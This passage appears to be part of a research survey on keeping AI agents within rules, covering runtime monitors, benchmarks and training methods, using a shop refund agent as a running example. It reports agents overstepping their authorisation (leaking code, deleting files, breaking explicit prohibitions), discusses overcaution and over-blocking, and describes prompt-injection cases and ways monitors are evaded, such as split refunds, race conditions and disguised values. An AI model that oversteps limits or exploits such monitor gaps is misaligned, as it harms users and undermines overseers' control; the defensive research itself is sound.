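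Delaying a decision can provide evidence that was missing at first. In one of their examples, an agent follows an untrusted setup guide and saves a small script in a software project. Many legitimate guides ask for such scripts, so the policy cannot determine whether to allow this one. The monitor holds the change while the agent keeps working. When the script later runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider, the policy blocks the transfer, and the attempt makes the held script easy to judge.

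A language model or a person makes that final judgement, so Hempel and colleagues guarantee *confinement* but not *authorisation*. Confinement means that no effect leaves the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This holds even if the agent is entirely hostile, provided that the isolation works and there are no other channels. Authorisation means that the monitor releases only the right effects, which they cannot guarantee because the judge can be wrong and an attacker may try to persuade it.

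### Proofs that assume nothing about the model

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a guarantee of the confinement kind for explicit rules. Their main example is an agent that tests a company's websites for security holes with the company's permission. It may send only two kinds of read-only web request, only to the company's own addresses, and at most 10,000 of them. A *contract* records these limits. Before each action, the monitor tests five conditions:

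1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this type of action.
3. No prohibition covers it.
4. The running total, including this action, stays within budget.
5. Any declared disclosure of data goes to a permitted recipient.

The theorem is that, for any finite sequence of actions an agent might propose, the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The proof goes one action at a time. The record of allowed actions starts empty, so it satisfies the contract. If the monitor denies the next action, the record doesn't change. If it allows the action, the five conditions hold, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so the result holds even for an agent that an attacker has hijacked or one that is deliberately hostile. David and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

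The proof is short because the conclusion nearly follows from the definition of the monitor. It is much harder to satisfy the assumptions, which are that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and that the monitor reads each action correctly. Lean did not check either assumption for any real system, as the paper states.

Both can fail in ordinary ways. If the payment system treats "1042" and "01042" as the same order but the monitor keeps separate totals for them, a customer can collect $500 twice. The proof also assumes that actions happen one at a time. Two $300 requests might arrive at the same instant, and if the check reads the total for both before recording either, it will read zero both times and approve both, for a total of $600. To prevent this, the programmer has to make reading and updating the total a single step.

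The two assumptions can also conflict. A monitor placed at the agent's tools sees a clearly labelled refund of $300 on a given order, but Hempel and colleagues point out that it misses the actions of any script the agent writes and runs. Moving the monitor to the edge of the virtual machine catches those actions, but there they appear only as file and network traffic. David and colleagues warn that a monitor deep in the operating system cannot distinguish between types of web request when the traffic is encrypted. KAIROS decrypts the traffic at the boundary, so the operator must also trust the component that decrypts it.

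David and colleagues show that no program can examine an arbitrary new tool and always determine whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The proof relates this to the halting problem, the result that no program can predict for every other program whether it will finish. A monitor can still block a forbidden action when the tool attempts it, without having predicted the attempt, as long as the tool cannot bypass the monitor.

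Ray similarly proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and can test whether they are at zero. A shop using such a language could write a rule that never applies and have no reliable tool to warn it. Ray also shows that a program can always tell when the totals only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. The per-order refund limit and most spending caps and quotas are of this simpler type.

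### Approving each action separately

The split refund is a small case of a wider problem. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call it a *compositional authorization failure*, in which the guard approves every action individually but the actions together break the overall policy. A monitor with memory solves the problem when the policy sets a cumulative limit, but their main theorem concerns rules for which memory of a single run is not enough.

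Suppose the shop's agent can see a customer's full record, including her address, and the policy says that refunds may depend on the order and the damage but not on where she lives. Let D(r) be the part of a record r that the agent may take into account. The rule compares pairs of conversations:

if the requests match and D(r) = D(r′), then the refunds must match

Two customers report the same damage to the same kettle. One gets $300 and the other, who lives in a poorer district, gets $100. Each refund is under the limit and might be reasonable by itself, so only comparing them reveals a breach. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but must not let the private reasons why she is busy affect which times it offers.

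A single conversation, compared only with itself, always satisfies the rule. A monitor that examines one conversation at a time and never flags a compliant one therefore cannot flag any conversation, so it misses every breach. This is true however capable the monitor is, and whether or not it uses a language model.

This result depends heavily on counting each individual conversation as compliant. A manager who knew that the address had caused the $100 offer would hardly call flagging it a false alarm. A second theorem in the paper avoids this problem. It shows that any outcome a monitor might see could have come from a fair agent by chance or from an unfair agent because of the address, so one conversation is not enough to tell them apart.

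This result is consistent with Schneider's proof that running several monitors together enforces all of their rules at once. Ten checks that each cap one call at $500 enforce ten caps of $500, but no collection of such checks can enforce a limit per order. A rule about pairs of conversations is not a safety property in Schneider's sense, so his monitors could not enforce it.

The shop could still accept false alarms, for instance by sending every refund to a manager once the agent has opened the address. It could also run the agent again on the same complaint with a different address and compare the results. Because the model samples its output, a single difference could be chance, and even repeated runs would give only statistical evidence. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way. Or the shop could keep the address out of the agent's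 context, so that it wouldn't need to detect the address's direct influence.

### The confused deputy

A check can also approve an action because the agent has the authority to take it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy coined the term *confused deputy* for a program that is led to use its valid authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hempel and colleagues apply the term to an agent that follows injected instructions while staying within its permissions.

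A stranger's email might persuade the shop's agent to refund $400 on an order the stranger never placed and send the money to the stranger's card. The request comes from the shop's own agent with a valid credential, goes through the gateway, and is under the $500 limit, so the check applies its rule correctly and approves the refund. The limit still caps the loss on that order, but it does not prevent the theft.

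Also checking on whose behalf the agent is acting solves part of the problem. The shop could require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund goes to the card used to pay for it. Both facts, like the approvals, have to come from the shop's records. These requirements block the theft, but a refund would still pass the check if injected text led the agent to give it to a logged-in customer who didn't ask for it and isn't owed it.

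KAIROS is meant to close more of the gap by tracking where the values in an action came from, so that a card number taken from a stranger's email counts as untrusted. The monitor is outside the agent, so it can only infer where a value came from by following values as they enter and leave the agent. Hempel and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. They claim only confinement against an agent that does.

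### From the intended rule to the written one

Even a perfect monitor enforces any mistake made in translating the policy into code, as the Cedar rule did with refunds of exactly $500. Schneider's example policy forbids sending messages after a file read. The word "send" has to cover every way the program can send a message, and he warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system, where a programmer can overlook them.

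Limited evidence suggests that language models cannot yet do this translation dependably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A shop would probably get better results with a simple rule such as a refund limit, which is less complicated than a planning problem. The review gives seven of its nine main claims its lowest certainty rating.

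A translation can be valid in form but wrong in meaning, and a proof of enforcement will not reveal the error. The proof covers only the rule as written, at the points where the monitor observes the agent's actions. For the shop, it could show that the refund tool never pays more than $500 on one order without an approval on file. The people who run the shop must still judge whether $500 was the right limit and whether the customers deserved their refunds.

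## Experiments with rules in the prompt under ordinary use

A rule in a system prompt has no proof like the monitor's, so its reliability has to be tested experimentally. The simplest experiments involve no attacker. Researchers give an agent a rule or a task with limits, leave the forbidden action technically possible, and count how often the agent takes it.

### Chat assistants in 2025

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of real chat assistants and found that they contained an average of 5.1 *guardrails*, instructions that an examiner can mark as kept or broken. To test how many rules a model could follow, they added between 1 and 20 to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain words under certain conditions. The test contained no hostile messages or conflicting instructions. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass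 rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew.

The team also wrote test messages for 14 real prompts, including some messages that asked for things the prompt ruled out. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, was clearly better than GPT-4o at finding a relevant rule in a long context. Its advantage was smaller on tests where the user asked for something the rules forbade. In the shop example, o3-mini would improve more at remembering the $500 limit after forty messages than at keeping to it when the customer insists.

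These models are now old. Later studies mostly test agents that act through tools, and they count forbidden actions instead of forbidden wording.

### A company policy as the system prompt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline that work much like the refund example. The agent receives the company's policy as its system prompt, along with tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer from a script. Each of the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks has exactly one correct final database state under the policy. A program compares the actual final state with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer what she needed to know.

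The tools' code also enforces some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the model to follow them. The airline's policy sets a free baggage allowance by membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

Yao and colleagues removed the policy text from the prompt to measure how much it contributed. In the shop, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests it relied mostly on common sense. In the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% there. So the policy text affected behaviour only when the model was capable enough to use it and common sense wasn't a substitute.

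An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. Of 36 retail failures that were GPT-4o's fault, about 55% involved wrong details or wrong information, and 19% left part of the request undone. In the remaining 25%, the agent made the wrong decision because it misunderstood or ignored the shop's rules. The scoring can also miss broken rules. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) says that any policy violation scores zero, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without the required confirmation and still pass, because the database ends up the same.

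They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n trials succeed, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of succeeding four times in a row is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. GPT-4o's retail score fell from about 61% for one attempt to less than 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the eight-attempt score would be only 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often, and a shop that tested each task once could not tell which tasks the agent solved reliably.

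Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a second version in June 2025 and a third in March 2026. The second added a telecom setting in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The third includes *τ-Knowledge*, where the agent has to find the relevant policy among about 700 linked documents and can break a rule because it never brought that rule into its context. Sierra also corrected tasks in the older settings, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

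### Limits that an instruction only implies

A user who delegates a task rarely lists everything the agent must not do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied how well agents keep to such unstated limits. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. They turned each case into an *authorization contract* with three parts:

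- the user's instruction
- criteria for having completed the task
- specific actions that fall outside the authorisation

In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but exceeds its authorisation by posting the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

The team varied the original cases to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. The agent sees the instruction but not the list of unauthorised actions, and nothing it reads may name those actions or warn against them. The software doesn't block them either. Every task can be completed using only authorised actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any listed action the agent proposes.

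Each task also includes some pressure to overstep. The instruction might be vague, an old instruction might seem to still apply, or the authorised route might take more steps than a shortcut. The researchers distinguished 14 kinds of pressure, of which 12 are benign and two are malicious injections.

They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each model ran at low and high *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much it works through a problem before acting. Each also ran in three *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. Each of the 286 tasks ran once per configuration, for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

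Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the full record of each run and evidence of what had changed in the simulated environment, then decided whether the agent had taken a listed action. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's decisions and agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The listed violation was sending the full data export, with private set lists and guest lists. The agent sent the dates plus the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person counted this as a violation, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

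Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9% of runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5%).

Of the completed runs, 19.1% contained a violation, so completing the task did not show that a run had stayed within limits. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents, which modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks while appearing to finish the work.

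Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what she authorised in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added a pressure to each one, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But the judge counted only the listed actions, so the figure excludes any other way an agent overstepped.

The study makes four main comparisons, which differ in how well they support a causal conclusion:

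| Comparison | Rate of unauthorised action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | Same task, model and harness |
| Benign pressure and malicious injection | 23.5% and 17.6% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| No direct harm and direct harm | 20.8% and 17.9% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Agent didn't consult the user and did | 21.6% and 14.0% | Association only |

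More reasoning made no difference overall. In individual combinations of model and harness, the rate fell by up to 5.9 points or rose by up to 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between harmful and harmless violations wasn't significant either.

Models overstepped more often under benign pressure than under malicious injection. The gap was significant and had the same direction in all four models, so a model that ignores planted instructions can still overstep for ordinary reasons. The result does not show that attackers matter less than ordinary circumstances, because the injections were fixed texts that nobody adjusted after seeing how a model responded.

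The figures for consulting the user need more caution, because the agents themselves decided when to ask. An obvious boundary in a task may lead an agent both to ask and to comply, even if asking has no effect on compliance. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area, the odds of a violation were still about 40% lower when the agent had asked, but the adjustment doesn't account for differences between tasks in the same area. The simulated user also refused every listed action, while a busy person might approve one without reading carefully. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats the association as causal.

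### Rules that depend on hidden facts

Sometimes the rule is in the prompt and the agent still can't follow it, because it lacks a fact that the rule depends on. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts under fraud investigation but keeps the list of those accounts in a system that the agent can't read. One customer is on the list, another is not, and both send the same messages. The model's context is identical in both conversations, so it pays each refund with the same probability q. Its error rates are:

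violations among listed customers = q

over-blocking among other customers = 1 − q

The two error rates always add up to 1. Better training or a firmer prompt can change q, but lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount, so reducing both requires more information.

Wu and Gong (2026) tested a workplace version of this problem in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In one of their cases, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but nothing in the folder listing reveals the restriction. In another case, the agent reads two documents and emails a combined summary to an outside partner, with no indication that one document is confidential.

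Wu and Gong ran their benchmark of 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They first gave the agents a basic system prompt with instructions to be fast and proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. With that prompt, the agents broke company policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, without specifying which files or people the rules applied to. Violations fell to 122 of 300 runs (40.7%).

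Adding the rules prevented more than half of the violations, but the effect varied widely. With the rules in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy in 25% of risky cases, while GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, did so in 85%. Violations in the safe cases hardly changed, going from 18 to 17 of 300.

The models couldn't see the relevant facts, but they may have avoided some violations by using clues in the wording of requests, since the risky and safe cases were similar but not identical. For example, a model that has read a rule against sending internal data to outsiders may hesitate over a financial report even if nothing marks it as confidential. The models may also have become more cautious in general. The figures for safe cases wouldn't show this because they count only violations, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly. If caution alone had brought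 violations down to 40.7%, then by the formula above the models would have refused 59.3% of otherwise identical legitimate requests.

Wu and Gong also built an outside check called Sentinel and gave it the hidden facts about files and recipients. On the records of the basic-prompt runs, it would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations, with five false alarms. A simple filter that checked only visible text caught 122. The test favoured Sentinel, because it had complete information and its designers had also written the benchmark. The models with the rules in their prompts did not receive the hidden facts, so the experiment can't show whether a fully informed model would have done as well as Sentinel.

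### The same decision in five formats

An agent can also ask before taking an action that may exceed its authority. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when models do this. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as deleting a file. The model can act, ask for permission, request missing information, or refuse.

In one experiment, ten models judged 48 of these scenarios in five formats: a menu of options, the same menu with the order varied, a shorter version, a version written like a policy, and an open question. The facts and the decision stayed the same, but the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted with the format. The shift ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The format with the largest effect differed from model to model. A shop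 that measured its agent's caution with one prompt layout could therefore get a quite different result after rewriting the prompt without changing the policy.

The discrepancy was larger when the models had to carry out the tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often than they had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally can't identify the cause, because the tool version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. But the result suggests that asking an agent what it would do is an unreliable way to test it.

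Agreement with human judgement can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain risky words and for phrases about missing information. It matched the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But it changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important respect, such as whether a deletion could be undone.

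### Ambiguity or disobedience?

One could accept these results and still argue that the agents misunderstood their instructions rather than disobeyed them. On this view, an agent can guess wrongly when an instruction doesn't state its limits, and the user should write a clearer one.

This objection applies to much of AuthorizationBench, where nothing the agents saw named the forbidden action and vague instructions were one of the pressures. People also disagree about such limits. The three students who labelled DelegationBench agreed only moderately on whether an agent should act. The models read instructions more strictly than the students did when an instruction no longer asked for the proposed action. The share of the students' votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%, while every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points.

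A more direct test is to state the limit and see whether the violations stop. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, in which an eager agent might delete something important. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether the prompt explicitly stated what the user had authorised. In an initial comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate of out-of-scope actions was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it.

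Qu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in test design, because an agent that reads the limit no longer has to infer it. For someone writing a policy, the result is encouraging evidence that a clear rule works. But the sample was small. The percentages and the reported significance level are consistent with 13 violations in 76 pairs. Even with zero violations in 76 runs, the true rate could still be about 4%.

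In the larger follow-up study, removing the statement increased violation rates by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model the researchers compared across agent products. The agent product made a bigger difference. Violation rates were 5.4% to 27.7% in three products that mostly go ahead by default, and 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. This fits the association Zhang and colleagues found, although the products also differ in other ways.

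Pochampally's tests with explicit rules also support the objection. Three models received written policies that determined whether they should act or ask. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The same models made the correct decision every time at 17 points adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks. These were single decisions, not whole conversations, and with 68 calls per model, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%.

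Explicit prohibitions did not stop violations in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). The study gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which a client asks an agent to confirm a reported weakness in a website. The instructions made clear what was off limits, and the agent could get the requested result only by breaking that rule, so the correct response was to stop without the result. Agents broke the rule in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

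Unclear wording probably doesn't explain the violations. Each prohibition came in a short casual version and a formal one with numbered sections, and which version was used made no significant difference. In 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, the agent returned the result, which it could only have obtained by breaking the prohibition. A model judged the other runs, and the estimate combines both sets. Caldwell and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and its rates as an upper bound, because every task forced a choice between the goal and the rule.

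That forced choice may explain much of the difference between these studies:

| Study | Did the prompt state the limit? | Could the agent finish within it? | Runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, Claude Code comparison | Yes | Yes | 0.0% |
| Qu and colleagues, statement removed | No | Yes | 17.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not by name | Yes | 19.2% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | No | 13% to 66% |

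The tasks and models also differ, so the table can't isolate the cause. It does suggest that a stated rule works well when the agent has a permitted way to finish the task, and much less well when following the rule means failing. To test this, someone could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a permitted way to finish.

The shop's refund limit mostly resembles the favourable cases. The rule is explicit, the amount is in the context, and the agent can refer the customer to a manager. Without an attacker, a current model would probably follow the limit almost every time. It would be more likely to break the limit if no manager were on duty and the shop had told it to resolve every complaint the same day, because it then couldn't obey both instructions.

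A code check on the refund tool would resolve that conflict by enforcing the limit. It would help less with the vague tasks in AuthorizationBench, because a programmer can't encode a limit that nobody has stated. The shop can still withhold tools that a task doesn't need. An agent that can read a forum but not post there can't publish the user's code in a reply, however it interprets its instructions.

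## Experiments with training models to keep rules

Every agent in those experiments was already a trained model, so its behaviour reflected its training as well as its prompt. Developers train models to follow rules in two ways. They can teach a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows whatever policy a deployer writes in the system prompt. They can also teach it the content of a policy, so that it follows the policy even when it isn't in the model's context.

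The shop relies mainly on the ranking, because developers are unlikely to train a general-purpose model on one shop's $500 limit. Training on content suits rules the developer wants in every product, such as a ban on helping with fraud.

### Teaching the content of a policy

*Constitution training*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a difficult request, criticises the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for more training. People write the principles but don't have to grade each answer.

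*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, is for models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers first put the policy in the context and collect reasoning that applies it correctly. They then delete the policy and train the model to produce the same reasoning without it. In the shop's case, the training prompt would contain only the customer's demand for $800, while the reasoning would mention the $500 limit and conclude that a manager must approve the refund. Finally, a judge model that can read the policy scores new answers, and training rewards the better ones.

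The model generates the recalled policy as text, so it can recall the policy incorrectly. If it recalled the limit as $5,000, it would reason correctly from the wrong limit, and the context would not contain the right one to check against.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its current flagship model, describes training the model to follow the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The model works through many varied examples of how the document applies in real situations. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks. The aim is for the model to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. This is more ambitious than having it memorise a list of rules, and harder to test.

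### Ranking instructions by source

The instruction hierarchy also dates from 2024. The original version had three ranks, with none for the developer's message. Researchers trained models on artificial conflicts between instructions, in which the right answer followed the higher-ranking one.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, expresses the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B(0), the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. C(i) is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i.

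B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if some response is in both sets; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

The shop's refund rule forbids every response that grants a refund of more than $500 without approval. If the customer asks for an answer in Welsh, some allowed responses do that, so the model should write in Welsh. If she demands an unapproved $800 refund, no allowed response grants it, so the model should ignore the demand.

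Taken literally, this procedure would keep an emailed instruction to refund $400 to a stranger, because the instruction is compatible with the $500 limit and perhaps with everything the customer has asked for. To exclude it, the policy also needs the rule that tool output is never an instruction. The tests in *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) apply this rule, so a model fails if it follows an instruction in a tool result, even when it could still finish the original task.

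### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Guo and colleagues built their dataset for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each training item begins as a skeleton with three parts:

- a higher-ranking message that contains a rule, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi" or to keep a PIN secret
- an empty slot for a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the rule
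- a short Python program that grades the answer

The rules are deliberately easy to follow, because a wrong answer on a difficult task might only mean that the model wasn't capable enough, and training would teach it little about whom to obey. The grader is ordinary code because a model acting as judge makes mistakes, and training would reward answers that exploit them. A language model writes each skeleton, along with sample answers that should pass and others that should fail. The team discards skeletons whose graders misclassify these samples and reviews the rest by hand.

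A training item for the shop could contain the refund rule, an empty slot for the customer's message, and a few lines of code that fail any answer with an unapproved refund call above $500. The shop could put almost the same code in front of its payment system as a check. Using the code in training makes forbidden calls less likely, while the check blocks them.

During training, a second model, the attacker, fills the empty slot. It has no safety training, and its weights stay fixed. It proposes a message, checks whether the current version of the trained model passes the grader, and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The trained model then answers the final message several times, and the scores determine how its weights change. Because the attacker tests each message against the latest version of the model, its messages become harder as the model improves, while attacks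 from a fixed list would become easier.

A model could also score well by refusing anything that looks sensitive, so some items penalise refusals. In one, the higher-ranking message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, and a model that withholds the password fails.

### GPT-5-Mini before and after

The team applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Its average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which means that failures fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. The improvement varied between tests:

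| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 84% | 95% |
| System prompt against developer's message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |

Several of the 16 tests involve tasks unlike any in the training data, so the model learned something more general than how to protect PINs. But this didn't carry over to conflicts between the system prompt and the developer's message. OpenAI's injection test is a fixed set of attacks, so the 100% result applies only to those attacks.

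In another test, Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt and gave the model challenging conversations like those in real use. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and helpfulness improved. Training on rules about kiwis and JSON had made the model better at following a safety policy in its prompt. The result is evidence for training and prompting together, but only weak evidence about either alone.

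At a breach rate of 0.7%, someone who keeps trying can still succeed. If each difficult request had an independent 6.6% chance of success, someone would need about 10 requests for an even chance of at least one breach. At 0.7%, they would need about 99. A customer who stands to gain $800 might well send that many, or have a program send them. People who could revise their attacks did better than the 0.7% average suggests, succeeding on 11.7% of tasks against the trained model, down from 36.2%.

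The training also made GPT-5-Mini worse at ordinary requests. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### When the conflict comes from a tool

*IH-BENCHMARK* tests how well such training works across the industry. McCauley and his colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some scenarios the user contradicts the system prompt, while in others the user's request is innocent but a tool result contains the conflicting instruction. Some of the tool-result scenarios use simulated coding, retail and health-support systems, where the agent chooses its own tool calls and each call can change what later ones return.

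On average, models kept the higher-ranking rule in 84.6% of conflicts with users and 69.6% of conflicts with tool results. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models that scored well on one kind of conflict didn't always score well on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% on conflicts with users but only 61.2% on conflicts with tool results, a weakness that testing only with difficult users would not have revealed.

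How well models kept rules also depended on the type of rule. When the conflict came from a tool result, models protected restricted information in 80.3% of cases and avoided unauthorised actions in 77.7%, but kept to the expected format, such as the language of the answer, in only 49.8%. For most deployers, format errors are less serious than leaks or unauthorised actions. The difference may also mean that the models' general safety training helped prevent leaks and unauthorised actions, which McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out. Among 10,000 successful answers they examined, 96% also completed all or most of the user's task, so refusals don't account for the good results.

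Compliance also depended on the wording of the system prompt. When the prompt told the model to reject attempts to override the rule, average compliance in direct conflicts with users rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool results raised average compliance in the tool scenarios from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied by model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. A business that switches models and keeps its prompt can therefore find that a strong defence has become nearly useless.

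### Twelve ranks instead of four

A large company may need more priority levels than four roles provide. The shop's agent might read rules from head office, a regional manager's note and a branch's own instructions, all under the same role label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, attached a priority number to each instruction and tested whether models could follow those priorities. Their 853 tasks have up to 12 priority levels, and the conflicts between instructions are obvious, with no attempt to deceive.

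Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI had earlier reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The new scores are lower partly because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should win. The coding tasks have about six such instructions each, and a model that satisfied each one 86% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of the tasks. The number of levels also matters. In a separate comparison, when the researchers increased the levels from 6 to 12 and added conflicts, but kept the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

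GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort, but extra effort made no overall difference in AuthorizationBench. A plausible reason is that comparing explicit priorities is a calculation that benefits from more steps, whereas AuthorizationBench required agents to infer an unstated limit.

Irrelevant details of notation also affected the results. Switching from a format where the lowest number takes priority to one where the highest does lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each on the coding tasks. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the priority numbers slightly without changing their order, at least 8% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse for five of the six models tested. Some of those changes may be ordinary sampling variation, but code that compares two numbers would give the same result every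 time.

### Steering the model while it runs

Training isn't the only way to give some text more weight. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, leave the weights alone and change the model's computation as it reads a prompt. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies some of the terms in attention's weighted sum:

output = Σ α(t) · m(t) · v(t)

Here α(t) is the attention weight on position t, and v(t) is the list of numbers that the position supplies. The multiplier m(t) is 3.5 for the higher-ranking instruction, 0.25 for the conflicting lower-ranking one, and 1 for everything else. In an invented example, the attention weight is 0.2 on the shop's rule and 0.6 on the customer's demand. The multipliers change these to 0.7 and 0.15, so the rule goes from a third of the demand's weight to more than four times it. A model has many attention units, called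 *heads*, working in parallel. V-Steer adjusts only the heads where the lower-ranking text contributes more to the first token of the answer than the higher-ranking text.

In simple conflicts between instructions, such as which language to answer in, open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in fewer than 18% of cases without steering and in 70% to 92% with it. Emphasizing in the prompt that the rule always applied never brought compliance above 32%. On a broader benchmark, steering combined with a prompt matched or beat a recent training method for three of four models, but the best steered score was only 65.6%.

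V-Steer requires the conflicting passages to be identified. A cruder version boosts the whole system prompt and weakens the whole user message, including the question. This version lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Under a gentler setting, the score fell only to 64.2%, and the model followed the system prompt in 60.6% of simple conflicts. The method also requires access to the model's internal computation, which a shop doesn't have if it rents a model over the internet. The customer's demand still carries some weight, so the model can break the policy.

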